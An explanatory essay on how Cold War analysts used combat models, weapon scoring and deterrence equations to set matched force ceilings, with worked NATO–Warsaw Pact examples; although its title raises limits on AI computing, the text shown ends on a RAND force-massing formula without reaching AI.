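# Using Combat Models to Set Matched Arms Limits, and Whether the Method Works for AI

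## What it means to set a force limit from a model

In arms control, rival states agree to restrict the weapons or forces they hold. A combat model is a set of rules that turns assumptions about two forces into an estimate of how a war between them would go. During the Cold War, especially in its last years, analysts used combat models to ask how far two rivals could cut their forces before either could attack with a good chance of success. Some researchers now propose numerical limits on artificial intelligence, mostly on the computing power behind it, which raises the question of whether the same method would work for AI.

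Two rivals that agree to cut their forces must decide at what number to stop. If they stop too early, they keep most of the cost and danger. If they cut too far, a defender may have too few troops to cover its border, or a small hidden stockpile may be enough to decide a war. Such an agreement is a matched, or reciprocal, reduction, in which each side cuts on condition that the other does too, though not necessarily by the same amount. A side's ceiling is the largest number of a counted item it may hold after the reduction.

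Most of the early work concerned Central Europe, where NATO, the Western alliance, faced the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The two alliances opened talks on mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR) in Vienna in 1973 and ended them in 1989 without a treaty. A new negotiation produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It set ceilings on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia withdrew in 2023, and Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks what a ceasefire in Ukraine might still use from it. Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons through a separate series of agreements, from the first limits on missile launchers in 1972 to the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. Proposals to limit AI are much more recent. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month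 pause in training the most powerful systems, and later authors have suggested caps on computing power.

### The forms of matched cut

Suppose East has 16,000 tanks and West has 10,000, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The table shows the forces each side would have under four bargains that sound fair.

| Bargain | East | West | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages: each cuts 25% | 12,000 | 7,500 | 1.6 |
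| Equal numbers: each removes 4,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2.0 |
| Equal ceiling of 12,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Unequal cuts to parity at 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.0 |

Cutting both sides by the same percentage preserves the original ratio, however deep the cut. Cutting the same number of tanks from each side worsens the ratio for the side that started with fewer. An equal ceiling restrains only a side that is above it, and in this example West would not have to cut any tanks and could build 2,000 more. Parity, meaning equal holdings, requires East to give up four times as many tanks as West.

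The alliances in Vienna divided along these lines. The Warsaw Pact, which had more of nearly everything on the ground, proposed equal percentages, while NATO wanted a common ceiling. Lussier (1990), in *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, calculated for the US Congressional Budget Office that Pact ground forces in Central Europe had an advantage of about 1.6 to 1 once both sides had fully mobilised. NATO's proposed treaty, with its equal ceilings, would bring the ratio down to 1.0, and the Pact would give up about 40,000 tanks to NATO's 3,000 or so. If the United States then made further cuts to its forces for NATO, in proportion to the Pact's reductions, the ratio would return to 1.6.

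Twenty years earlier, the CIA's *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions Between NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (1970) had described this difficulty as the central dilemma of the talks: large symmetrical cuts would be risky for NATO, and the asymmetrical cuts that might correct the imbalance would be hard to negotiate. The effect of a cut also depended on which troops it covered. Foreign troops made up 46% of the Pact's manpower in the region and 38% of NATO's, so cutting only foreign troops by an equal percentage would shrink the Pact's forces more. A 10% cut would remove about 38,000 men from the Pact and 29,000 from NATO.

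### Which kind of stability

A ratio matters because of what it implies about the chance of a successful attack. Analysts usually discuss this as stability, a word with several meanings. *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability* (Davis, Howe and colleagues, 1989), a study for the Pentagon by the RAND research institute, distinguishes them. A balance has force-posture stability if the defender would probably prevail when invaded and both sides know it. "Posture" includes the forces' location, training and readiness as well as their number. Crisis stability, in the study's usage, concerns how likely a military crisis is to arise. Arms-race stability concerns the pressure on each side to build more, and political stability concerns how real or imagined imbalances affect debate at home.

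An imbalance of forces does not always make a crisis likely. The United States could overwhelm Canada, yet nobody expects a military crisis between them, for reasons unrelated to the size of their armies. A single measure can also help in one respect and hurt in another. For example, a country may save money by keeping fewer soldiers on active duty and relying on reservists. This can be adequate for defence, but in a crisis the country must call up the reservists, which looks to a nervous neighbour like preparation for an attack. For this reason, Davis (1988), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, preferred a moderate number of ready forces already in place to a larger number that would have to mobilise.

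Analysts usually model only force-posture stability because combat models can work with tanks, distances and arrival dates. They have no comparable way to compute whether a government will want a war in ten years. Davis and colleagues warn against treating force-posture stability as the whole of stability. They imagine a Europe with very small forces, where an attack has become somewhat more likely to succeed but relations have improved so much that war is less likely overall. If relations then worsen, the weakness in the posture matters again, and the low ceilings still apply.

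Even force-posture stability has a part that is hard to measure, because it depends on what the would-be attacker believes. RAND's *Conventional Forces in Europe* defines conventional stability by the degree to which both sides think they could achieve their aims in wartime. The two sides may calculate this differently. American analysts in 1970 assumed that Soviet commanders would accept equal numbers on the quiet parts of the front, but the CIA paper cites intelligence that Soviet planners wanted a 2 to 1 advantage even there. Soviet planners may therefore have thought a defence quite solid when American analysts thought it marginal.

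### Working back from a result to a limit

Calibration means choosing a desired result, such as a failed attack, and using a model to work back to the force limit that produces it. It takes five steps, and at nearly every one the analyst has to make a choice that others could dispute.

The first step is to choose a war: who attacks, where, with which allies and after how much warning. Lussier's ratio of 1.6 assumes that the whole Warsaw Pact fights, and it falls to 1.2 if the Soviet Union fights alone. Timing matters as much. In 1970 the Pact could assemble its full force for Central Europe in about three weeks, while American reserve divisions would begin to arrive no sooner than 120 days after mobilisation. An attack in the fourth week would therefore be a very different war from an attack in the fifth month.

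Next, the analyst puts the forces on a common scale. The CIA counted 820,000 Pact troops in the region against 750,000 for NATO, a ratio of 1.1, but 13,797 tanks against 6,343, a ratio of 2.2. NATO's *Report on the Study of Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1970), which also covered the three westernmost military districts of the Soviet Union, gives 22,000 tanks against 6,000, a ratio of 3.7. Lussier combined different kinds of weapons by giving each weapon a quality score and adding up the scores. These totals leave out troop skill, supplies and communications, and Lussier says they cannot predict who would win.

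The third step is to run the model, and there are three main types. An equation takes a few quantities, such as the two totals and the share that each side holds in reserve, and gives an answer that anyone can check by hand, but it leaves out most of what happens in a battle. A computer simulation tracks the war day by day, including losses, terrain and the movement of reserves, but its result depends on so many settings that an outsider will struggle to tell which ones mattered most. In a human war game, people play the commanders, so deception and bad judgement can affect the result, but few teams can replay a game often enough to know whether the outcome was luck. Davis and colleagues used all three types in one project. They began with a formula for the advantage an attacker could gather on its main lines of advance, then used a simulation, and studied counterattacks in what they called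 a "gaming mode", stopping after each simulated day to revise the orders.

Thomson (1988), in *An Unfavorable Situation*, points out that history suggests wars have often depended on the quality of generals and the will of nations, which nobody can estimate in advance. A model of any type can therefore give at most a probable outcome with such things held equal. Thomson still thought this better than debating without analysis, because governments would go on making policy from their impressions of the balance anyway.

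The analyst must then state what counts as stable. Davis and colleagues list several standards that NATO might have applied to a successful defence. The least demanding was that the army hold out long enough for a credible nuclear threat. A stricter standard was to deny the attacker any strategically significant victory. The next was to hold the border or win back lost ground by counterattack, and the most demanding was to destroy the invading army as well. They suggested that NATO should be able to defend near the border in most plausible cases and restore the old boundary even in the unlikely worst ones. A force that meets the first standard may fall far short of the last, so two analysts with the same model and data can recommend different limits.

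Finally, the analyst works back to the force limit. NATO's planners tried this in 1970 with hardly any model. Their earlier studies had imposed a percentage cut and then examined what was left. The October report proposed instead to establish first the minimum force that NATO needed, and then the force that the Pact could keep against it. NATO's *First Draft of the Working Group Report* (1970), from the same month, gave figures. It took from military experience the rule that a 2 to 1 advantage is generally enough for a successful attack, and judged that NATO could accept that ratio overall. It arrived at 10,000 tanks and a million men for the Pact, and 5,000 tanks and half a million men for NATO.

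In symbols, let D be the defender's force and r the stability threshold, the highest ratio of attacker to defender at which the model still has the attack fail. The attacker's ceiling A is then

A = r × D.

If the defender has 5,000 tanks (D) and the permitted ratio (r) is 2, the attacker's limit (A) is 10,000. The weak point is the choice of r. Under the draft's rule, an attack would succeed at 2 to 1, so its limits would have left the Pact with just enough tanks to win. The final report dropped that rule and instead cited Soviet doctrine, which required 3 to 1, a standard by which a 2 to 1 balance looks safe. Taken literally, the new ratio would have let the Pact keep 15,000 tanks, though neither army had changed between the two papers. Both papers also concede that an attacker can mass its forces in one place, so the defender may be badly outnumbered there even if the overall ratio is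 sound.

The formula also leaves open how low both ceilings can go, because it fixes only the relation between them. Two sides can be equal with 20,000 tanks each or with 200 each, but the defender must cover the same length of border in both cases. Davis (1988) therefore began from a "defensive minimum", enough ready forces to cover the front and keep a reserve. Davis put it at roughly 25 to 35 equivalent divisions, a unit of ground strength measured against an American armoured division, and treated everything above it as excess. The American officials of 1970 had found no such minimum, and wrote that current analysis could not establish "with any precision or confidence" a threshold beyond which cuts became unacceptable. They thought a freeze might serve NATO better than reductions unless an agreement could bring both sides to roughly equal levels.

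Complicated models are hard to solve backwards, so analysts often run them forwards, trying one candidate limit after another. SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, took a similar approach for a working paper by NATO (1972). It assumed cuts of 10% to 30% in Central Europe and assessed the risk from five ways the Soviet Union might then redeploy its troops. Epstein (1990), in *Conventional Force Reductions*, used a model of combat over time to test three successive stages: the cuts the Pact had already announced, the CFE limits, and equal forces at half the CFE level. In the model, NATO's security improved at each stage. Davis and colleagues, using a different model, were more cautious about equal forces at very low levels.

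### An allowance for what inspection may miss

All of this assumes that each side holds what it declares. A sixth step makes room for the possibility that it does not. If a rival could keep an undeclared force h without detection, the defender has to plan against the declared force and the hidden one together, and the safe ceiling falls to

A = (r × D) − h.

In the example above, where r is 2, a hidden stock of 1,000 tanks would lower the Pact's ceiling from 10,000 to 9,000. The same 1,000 tanks would matter far more if both sides had already cut to 2,000. Davis and colleagues cited possible cheating as one reason to test how the balance behaves when the true ratio differs from the agreed parity.

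How large h should be depends on inspection, which involves both monitoring and verification. Monitoring means gathering information, such as satellite photographs, inspectors' counts and intercepted messages. Verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping to the agreement. A photograph may show forty tanks at a depot, but somebody still has to decide whether the treaty allows them to be there. The CFE Treaty provided for the two tasks separately. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, satellites monitored the forces, while a joint consultative group settled disputes about verification and the treaty's meaning.

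In their 1970 report, NATO's planners did not expect to detect every violation. Secret intelligence would supply most of the information, and open inspection would clear up ambiguities and provide evidence that NATO could show a violator. The planners wanted to focus on breaches large enough to threaten the alliance's security because quarrels over small details could do more harm than good, though they accepted that persistent small violations would add up. Judging how large a breach must be to matter requires an estimate of how a war would go, which is why a combat model is needed here too. Davis (1988), writing about limits on troop readiness, argued that negotiators should compare the danger of a limit they cannot fully verify with the danger of having no limit, which he judged to be considerable.

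## Weapon scores and simple equations of combat

Rival armies rarely have the same mix of weapons. One may have more tanks and the other more artillery, so the ratio of their strengths depends on how analysts score each type of weapon.

### Raw counts and weighted scores

The simplest method is to count each kind of item separately. *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier, 1988), another Congressional Budget Office study, reproduces Pentagon figures in which the Warsaw Pact had 230 divisions to NATO's 121, about 52,000 tanks to 24,000, and 42,000 artillery pieces to 18,000. The Pact's lead disappears in a count of active ground troops that includes France and Spain but only the Pact forces meant for Central Europe, which gives NATO 2,385,000 and the Pact 2,292,000. Divisions are also a poor unit because their sizes differ. An American heavy division had more than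 16,000 soldiers and a Soviet tank division about 10,500.

Raw counts suit treaties because they need little judgement, but they ignore quality. Lippert (2024), in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, notes that under the CFE Treaty a tank built in 1955 counted the same as one built in 1990. A party could therefore meet its ceiling by scrapping its oldest tanks, and lose a much smaller share of its strength than of its tanks.

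In the 1970s the US Army developed a scoring method that accounted for weapon quality, known as WEI/WUV (weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values). Analysts first score each weapon against a standard weapon of the same type on firepower, mobility and ability to survive attack. The standard tank was the American M60A1, with an index of 1.00, and the newer M1A1 scored 1.34. Analysts then multiply each score by a weight for the weapon's type, which reflects how much tanks, for example, contribute to a division's task compared with mortars or rifles. The Army set these weights by pooling the opinions of military experts.

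Lussier scores an illustrative American division. Its 150 M60A3 tanks, at 1.11 each, and 150 M1 tanks, at 1.31 each, count as 363 standard tanks. Tanks have a weight of 94, so they contribute 34,122 points. The division's 690 antitank weapons add 25,112 and its attack helicopters 5,777. With everything else, the total is 122,305. A standard US armoured division scored 130,458, so this one is worth 0.94 of an armoured division equivalent (ADE). RAND's equivalent division (ED) is a similar unit. ADE and ED totals are comparable only if the analysts used the same weights and reference division.

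On this scale, the 121 Pact divisions available for Central Europe counted as 75 ADEs and NATO's 72 divisions as 49. The Pact's advantage fell from about 1.7 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, mainly because NATO's divisions were larger and its weapons generally better. France supplied about a fifth of NATO's divisions but only 8% of its ADEs, so an analyst who counted divisions would worry much more about whether France would fight than one who counted ADEs.

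The scores cover only ground weapons, and Lussier thought that leaving out supply and aircraft probably understated NATO's strength. The defence analyst William Kaufmann, whom Lussier cites, valued NATO's aircraft at two and two-thirds ADEs, enough to lower the Pact's ratio by about 5%. Adding up points also treats the thousandth tank as worth as much as the first, which implies that an army should buy only the weapon with the most points per dollar.

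Lussier expected small errors in the scores to cancel out between the two sides, which is reasonable if the errors affect both sides equally. But a weight that overvalues tanks favours whichever side has more of them. Suppose East has 1,000 tanks and 400 artillery pieces, and West has 700 tanks and 800 artillery pieces, all of standard quality. The first row of the table uses the weights from Lussier's worked division, and the second counts an artillery piece as half a tank.

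| Weights | East's score | West's score | Side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 94, artillery piece 99 | 133,600 | 145,000 | West, by 9% |
| Tank 94, artillery piece 47 | 112,800 | 103,400 | East, by 9% |

If the two sides had agreed to equal scores, West would have to give up about 115 artillery pieces under the first set of weights, while East would have to give up 100 tanks under the second. The side with the higher score changes when the value of an artillery piece passes three-quarters that of a tank. Inspectors could count both weapons perfectly and still not know which set of weights is right. Even a single army may want more than one set, because a weapon's contribution depends on whether the unit is attacking or defending.

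### A scale based on one soldier

Lippert has proposed a newer scoring method for a possible agreement between NATO and Russia, called the Quantitative Approach to Conventional Arms Control (QuACAC). A standard infantry soldier scores 1, and analysts score every piece of equipment against that soldier. An unarmed transport vehicle might score 5. Soldiers and equipment then go into one total:

T = E × (100 + Em − Es)/100 + P × (100 + Pm − Ps)/100.

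E is the score of all the equipment and P is the number of personnel, where a reservist who seldom trains may count as less than one. The other terms are percentages. Em and Pm raise the totals for advantages such as good maintenance or high morale, and Es and Ps lower them for weaknesses such as poor supply or units that don't share a language. For example, a force might have 200,000 points of equipment and 50,000 soldiers. If good maintenance adds 10% to the equipment score, poor supply subtracts 5% from it, and low morale subtracts 20% from the personnel score, the total is 210,000 + 40,000, or 250,000.

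The method makes explicit some factors that WEI/WUV omits, but someone still has to choose the numbers. Lippert concedes that one analyst might give Russia's T-14 tank 105 points and another 125. That 19% gap, for a single model of tank, is wider than either side's lead in the table above. Analysts are likely to differ more on morale or political unity.

Lippert argues that the method would let negotiators debate stated numbers instead of intuitions or opaque simulations, revise the totals when a country changed alliance or bought better weapons, and trade one kind of weapon for another. In Lippert's example, Russia accepts limits of 1,500 tanks and 200 combat aircraft, and NATO accepts 700 tanks and 400 aircraft. If the weapons are of equal quality, the two forces have the same score only if one aircraft is worth exactly four tanks. The formula makes that assumption easy to see but gives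 neither party a reason to accept it.

Neither Lippert nor Lussier offers the scores as a forecast of who would win. To predict the winner, analysts have often used rules of thumb. Many experts thought that an attacker needed a ratio of at least 3 to 1 at the point of attack, but they agreed less about the ratio needed across the whole theatre. Lussier found that most estimates of the highest ratio NATO could withstand lay between 1.2 and 2.0. Under Lussier's middle set of assumptions about mobilisation, the Pact's ratio settled at around 1.6, which is safe by some of these estimates and dangerous by others.

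### Lanchester's square law

A simple equation can show where such a threshold might come from. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known example during the First World War. It describes a battle in which every unit can fire at the enemy, and each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting.

Let A be the number of attacking units and D the number of defending units. Each attacking unit destroys k defending units a day. A defending unit is e times as effective, perhaps because it fires from prepared positions, so it destroys e × k attacking units a day. The losses are then

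dA/dt = −e × k × D

dD/dt = −k × A.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives A × dA = e × D × dD. It follows that the quantity A² − e × D² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is negative at the start, the attackers run out first, so the attack fails when A² is less than e × D². Taking square roots gives the condition

A/D < √e.

The stability threshold r is therefore the square root of e. If a defending unit is 2.25 times as effective as an attacking one, r is 1.5, and 5,000 defenders can hold off up to 7,500 attackers. Near the threshold, a small difference in numbers has a large effect. An attack by 7,000 units fails and leaves about 1,800 defenders, but an attack by 8,000 succeeds with about 2,800 attackers left.

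The squares arise because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. To make up for being outnumbered 2 to 1, a defender must be four times as effective, and the 3 to 1 rule implies a defender nine times as effective. The range of 1.2 to 2.0 that Lussier reports for a whole theatre corresponds to e between 1.44 and 4.

No inspector can measure e, which combines the effects of terrain, fortification, training and the quality of weapons. Suppose negotiators assume that e is 2.25 and allow one side 7,500 units against the other's 5,000. If e is really 1.44, the threshold force ratio is only 1.2, and the larger side wins with 4,500 units left.

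The result also depends on the form of the equation. Lanchester also described a linear law, which fits a series of duels, or fire aimed at an area instead of particular targets. Under that law r equals e itself, so the same defender with the same advantage could withstand 11,250 attackers instead of 7,500. Researchers have fitted these laws to real battles with mixed results.

The square law also treats the war as one battle, so it ignores the attacker's ability to concentrate forces. Suppose the 5,000 defenders must guard two sectors with 2,500 units in each, and cannot move between them. An attacker with 7,000 units has an overall ratio of 1.4 to 1, which is too low to win a single battle against all the defenders. But the attacker can send 5,000 units against one sector and leave 2,000 facing the other. At odds of 2 to 1, the attack succeeds and about 3,300 attackers survive. They join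 the 2,000, and together they outnumber the remaining defenders by more than 2 to 1, which is enough to win the second sector too.

For the same reason, Lussier says the theatre-wide ratio an attacker needs depends on how quickly each side can move its forces. Even when the Pact's overall advantage was moderate, its local advantage in parts of northern Germany could exceed 3 to 1. The square law also leaves out retreat, reinforcement and supply. Its battles end only when one side has nothing left, though real armies usually break off long before that.

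### From a ratio to a number

Lanchester's law gives a value for r but, like the ceiling formula A = r × D, it fixes only a ratio. In the equations, 7,000 attackers do exactly as well against 5,000 defenders as 70 do against 50. Setting an actual number of tanks or divisions requires a further assumption.

One such assumption concerns the ground the defender must cover. The front in Central Europe was about 800 kilometres long. If one division can hold 30 kilometres, the defender needs about 27 divisions before it has any reserve. With r at 1.5, the attacker's ceiling would be about 40 divisions. Both numbers depend heavily on the 30-kilometre figure, which does not come from the combat equation. The defender's 27 divisions fall within the range of 25 to 35 equivalent divisions that Davis gave as a defensive minimum.

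Reinforcement from outside the treaty area also leads to an absolute number. Suppose both sides hold F divisions, and one of them can bring in R more before the other can respond. The attack fails if F + R is less than r × F, which means that F must be greater than

R/(r − 1).

If R is 5 divisions and r is 1.5, each side needs more than 10 divisions for the balance to be safe. If r is 2.0, the minimum falls to 5, and if r is 1.2, it rises to 25. The minimum safe force therefore varies fivefold across the range of expert opinion that Lussier reports. A hidden stock of weapons has the same effect as reinforcements because it does not shrink when the declared forces do.

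### Minimum arsenals for mutual deterrence

Nuclear weapons change the problem because the damage a country would suffer can deter it even if it expects to win. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model in which deterrence requires a minimum number of missiles as well as a suitable ratio. Its starting point resembles Lanchester's equations. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) reviews a version in which a country's stock of missiles falls as it fires them and as enemy missiles destroy them, and its civilian casualties rise as enemy missiles hit its cities. Each side chooses how fast to fire and how to divide its fire between enemy missiles and cities.

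They then added the flight time of missiles, which gives a country under attack a chance to launch before the missiles land, and uncertainty about which enemy launch sites are already empty. They worked out the best plan for a country that strikes first and expects the worst possible reply. If the plan targets both missiles and cities, the country fires at missiles first and later switches once to cities. A missile site becomes a less useful target as the war goes on because it is more likely to be empty.

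Deterrence depends mainly on how much retaliation remains possible after a first strike. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) model each side as having two thresholds of expected damage. A side will not start a war if the damage it expects is above the higher threshold, and it still regards war as an option if the damage is below the lower one. Between the two thresholds, deterrence is uncertain. On a graph of the damage each side can inflict on the other, the combinations that deter both form a cone, which begins some distance from zero and widens as arsenals grow.

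A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a missile fired at the other side's missiles destroys half a missile on average, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to be sure of deterring an attack. If it has M missiles and its rival has N, it is safe when

M − 0.5 × N ≥ 100.

When both sides have the same number of missiles, each needs at least 200. A country with 1,000 missiles can tolerate a rival with 1,800, a country with 400 can tolerate a rival with 600, and a country with 200 can't tolerate a rival with more than 200. The permitted ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.0 as the country's arsenal shrinks from 1,000 to 200, whereas in Lanchester's equation it is the same at every size.

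Now suppose each side would risk a war if it expected 40 or fewer missiles in reply. Two countries that start at 400 missiles each and cut equally are safe until they reach 200. Between 200 and 80 the result is uncertain, and below 80 a surprise attack becomes attractive to both. At zero neither can attack with missiles, but they must pass through the dangerous range to get there. Better missiles raise the safe minimum. If each missile fired destroyed 0.9 of a missile instead of 0.5, each side would need 1,000 to be safe.

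Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* that an arms race could lead to peace and a disarming race to war, depending on the weapons each side had at the start and end. In a model of this kind, two countries can cut safely as long as they stay inside the cone of mutual deterrence, so the risk of war depends on how far they cut and by what route. Missile defences can also push them out of the cone, because a country that can stop most of a retaliatory strike has less reason to fear one.

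Kugler and Zagare object that history does not fit the model well. By Intriligator and Brito's account, the United States and the Soviet Union entered the cone only around 1974. Before that, they passed through a period in which neither could deter the other, and then one in which only the stronger side could. Contentment with the existing order could explain why the United States did not attack. Kugler and Zagare find this explanation much less convincing for the Soviet Union and China, which were bitterly opposed while China's arsenal was still small. They argue that luck is the most plausible remaining explanation on the model's terms.

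They prefer a theory in which the danger comes when a dissatisfied country catches up with the dominant one and overtakes it. In this theory, leaders weigh what they would gain or lose relative to the existing situation, so they may still go to war even if it would do them great harm. About half of the recorded transitions of this kind among major powers led to a major war. If the theory is right, equal arsenals may be safe between two satisfied countries but dangerous when one wants to change the order, and counting missiles cannot reveal which case applies.

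The conclusions also depend on how the modeller defines deterrence. The sociologist Thomas Mayer changed the conditions for deterrence and attack, along with other parts of the model, and in some cases reached different results. In *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, Intriligator and Brito (1986) accepted that changing the assumptions of a theoretical model can change its results dramatically. Their minimum also depends on how much damage a government would accept, which nobody can observe, so it is best read as a warning that some minimum may exist.

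### How far a defender can cut if its resolve is believed

The missile model assumes that a country will retaliate if it can. Many theorists who shared this approach concluded that the superpowers should keep large arsenals. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) summarize the resulting advice as neither to "build down" by giving up the ability to inflict unacceptable damage nor to "build up" in search of an advantage. They consider the theory behind this advice flawed, and in their own models deterrence depends on whether the other side believes the threat as well as on how much damage it would do.

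*The Impact of Conventional Force Reductions on Strategic Deterrence* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2001) applies this idea to force cuts through a simple game. A challenger decides whether to try to take something a defender holds. If it tries, the defender either gives way or fights. The challenger likes an unopposed win best and a fight least, and it does not know whether the defender will fight.

Let g be what the challenger would gain if the defender gave way, c what it would lose in a fight, and p the probability, in the challenger's eyes, that the defender will fight. The challenger expects to gain (1 − p) × g and to lose p × c. It stays out if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives

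p ≥ g/(g + c).

Rearranging this shows how far the defender can cut its forces. To deter the challenger, a fight must inflict losses of at least g × (1 − p)/p. If the prize is worth 20 and the challenger sees a 20% chance of resistance, the losses must be at least 80. At a 50% chance, losses of 20 are enough, and at 80%, losses of 5. A defender that is widely expected to resist can therefore deter with much smaller forces.

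But cuts may weaken the challenger's belief that the defender will resist. Kilgour and Zagare give the example of Hitler, who seems to have read British disarmament in the 1930s as a sign that Britain was less willing to fight. Suppose a defender starts with a 50% chance of resisting and can impose a cost of 80. A cut that halves the cost to 40 raises the probability needed for deterrence from 20% to 33%. Deterrence still works if the challenger now puts the chance of resistance at 40%, but fails at 30%. In the model deterrence fails suddenly, so a series of harmless cuts is no evidence that the next one will be harmless.

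A small cut in the defender's strength can also do disproportionate damage to its credibility. The defender will fight if it prefers fighting to giving way, but the challenger can only guess at that preference. If the challenger thinks the defender is probably close to indifferent, even a slight cut can make the defender seem much less likely to fight.

Some governments have tried to save money by relying on a single, overwhelming threat, as the United States did with massive nuclear retaliation in the 1950s. Kilgour and Zagare argue that this generally works badly, because the threat of a huge response does not deter every small attack, and small conflicts can grow. They support deep nuclear cuts if a country also keeps credible forces for smaller wars. They think a US National Academy of Sciences proposal for about 300 warheads on each side is plausible, but say their models give them no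 special insight into the exact number. They also acknowledge that they have not found a practical way to measure how well a threat deters.

Their game covers cuts by the defender only. In a matched reduction the challenger also cuts its forces, which may reduce its hope of winning and the damage it can do, and so make the defender more willing to resist. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that each choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Modest forces are enough to keep the peace when defence has a strong advantage. If attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. The states do worst in between, where they need heavy armaments to deter each other. Deep matched cuts would therefore be easiest to sustain where defence has a strong advantage, which is the advantage that e represents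 in Lanchester's equation.

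## Simulated wars in Central Europe at equal, low force levels

By early 1989 both alliances had proposed equal ceilings below NATO's existing strength, but they had not settled how far below. The conventional view was that a successful defence needed about 40 divisions, whatever the Pact had. Davis (1991) recalled in *Analysis and the CFE Treaty*, a paper for Senator Joseph Biden, that on this view NATO could cut its forces by perhaps 5% even if the Pact accepted parity. A RAND team under Davis tested this view. It estimated the smallest force that could cover the front, worked out how an equally strong attacker could mass against it, and then simulated the war on a computer at several force levels.

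### The smallest force that can cover the front

Whether a defender can stop an equally strong attacker from breaking through at one point depends partly on how far apart the defender's forces are. Neighbouring tanks must be close enough to cover each other with fire, and reserves must arrive before the enemy is through the line. Distance also limited communication, because many army radios of the time worked only along a line of sight. Davis and colleagues compare the problem to six-man American football, in which a team must gain 15 yards for a first down instead of the usual 10 because a thinner defence is much easier to penetrate.

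Davis and colleagues define the operational minimum as the lowest density of forces with which a defender could hold a continuous line for about a week, or indefinitely against an equal enemy. This minimum can be set without knowing the attacker's total size, because an attacker can fit only so many divisions into one stretch of ground before they obstruct each other and become an easy target. In open country, Davis and colleagues put the limit at about six divisions on a 25-kilometre front. A single defending division there would face odds of about 6 to 1, however many more attacking divisions were waiting behind. If commanders think those odds intolerable even for a few days, they need a denser line.

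The estimate for Central Europe takes one line of arithmetic. The front was about 750 kilometres long, and the team treated 60% of it as "militarily usable". It allowed one equivalent division (ED) for every 25 usable kilometres, then added half as much again for reserves:

750 × 0.6 ÷ 25 × 1.5 = 27 EDs.

At 300 tanks per division, that comes to 8,100 tanks. At the time, NATO expected to have about 40 EDs, with 10,000 to 12,000 tanks, in the first month of a war, so by this estimate it could cut its forces by about a third.

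Other analysts had used the same kind of arithmetic and reached very different answers.

| Estimate | Front counted | Front per division | Result with 50% reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole front | 750 km | 25 km | 45 divisions |
| Narrow view of usable front | 300 km | 30 km | 15 divisions |
| Davis and colleagues | 450 km | 25 km | 27 EDs |

Analysts disagreed even about the length of the front. Their estimates ranged from about 680 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on whether they included the Danish sector and the Austrian border and how far they straightened the line. Using 1,000 kilometres in the RAND calculation would raise the minimum from 27 EDs to 36.

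The largest disagreement was over usable ground. Army officers disliked the term because a determined attacker can use almost any ground, as the German army showed in the Ardennes in 1940. Davis and colleagues agreed that the defender must cover the whole front, but thought it could cover difficult country more thinly. Their rule of thumb was one ED for 20 kilometres of open ground, 30 of mixed, 40 of rough and 60 of closed, such as dense cities or steep mountains. By this rule, an 80-kilometre sector with 40 kilometres of mixed ground, 24 of rough and 16 of closed needs 1.33 + 0.6 + 0.27, or 2.2 EDs. An analyst who instead treats 80% of the sector as usable mixed ground and ignores the rest gets 2.1. The shortcut is therefore accurate enough if the percentage comes from a careful study of the terrain, but many analysts took it from a model's database without checking its source.

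Defending forests and towns takes fewer tanks than defending open fields, but it takes many soldiers, because the defender has to watch every track. So the team made a second estimate in manpower, with no discount for unusable ground, and got 32 to 38 divisions' worth of troops. The smallest adequate force would have the weapons of 27 armoured divisions and the soldiers of several more divisions, and many of the soldiers would be mobile infantry. A tight treaty ceiling on armoured personnel carriers could therefore hurt the defence, even though one on tanks might not.

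The figure of 25 kilometres per division is the weakest part of the calculation. In the Second World War, armies expected a division to hold 10 to 15 kilometres. The US Army raised its standard from about 10 kilometres to about 25 in the 1960s, citing heavier firepower, armoured transport, helicopters and longer-range antitank missiles. Davis and colleagues looked for historical support on the Eastern Front, counting a wartime division as no more than 0.4 of a modern ED. At Kursk, the Soviet defenders held with a division for every 5 to 10 kilometres, equivalent to 12.5 to 25 kilometres per ED. In East Prussia, the Germans had 20 kilometres per division, or at least 50 per ED, and their line broke. These cases fit the rule, but they are few, and the armies differed in much besides density.

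The team said it had no rigorous basis for its rules of thumb, which came from published manuals, conversations with officers and its own reasoning. Its members could not agree on the manpower figures. They thought reasonable people could put the operational minimum anywhere from the low 20s to the mid-30s in EDs. Davis later narrowed the range to 22 to 27 EDs, or about 6,600 to 8,100 tanks, and described the minimum as a fuzzy threshold.

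### Massing at equal strength

The formula that Davis and colleagues used for an attacker's local advantage treats the front as nine sectors, each about the size of the stretch that NATO assigned to an army corps. The defender spreads its forward troops evenly. The attacker leaves a thin force on the quiet sectors and divides the rest among its main thrusts. The ratio C on each main sector, before either side commits its reserves, is

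C = [s × (A/D) × (1 − a) − q × (s − t) × (1 − d)] ÷ [t × (1 − d)].

A/D is the ratio of the attacker's force to the defender's across the whole theatre, s is the number of sectors, and t is the number of main thrusts. The attacker keeps a share a of its force in reserve, and the defender keeps a share d. The attacker accepts a force ratio of q to the defender in the quiet sectors.

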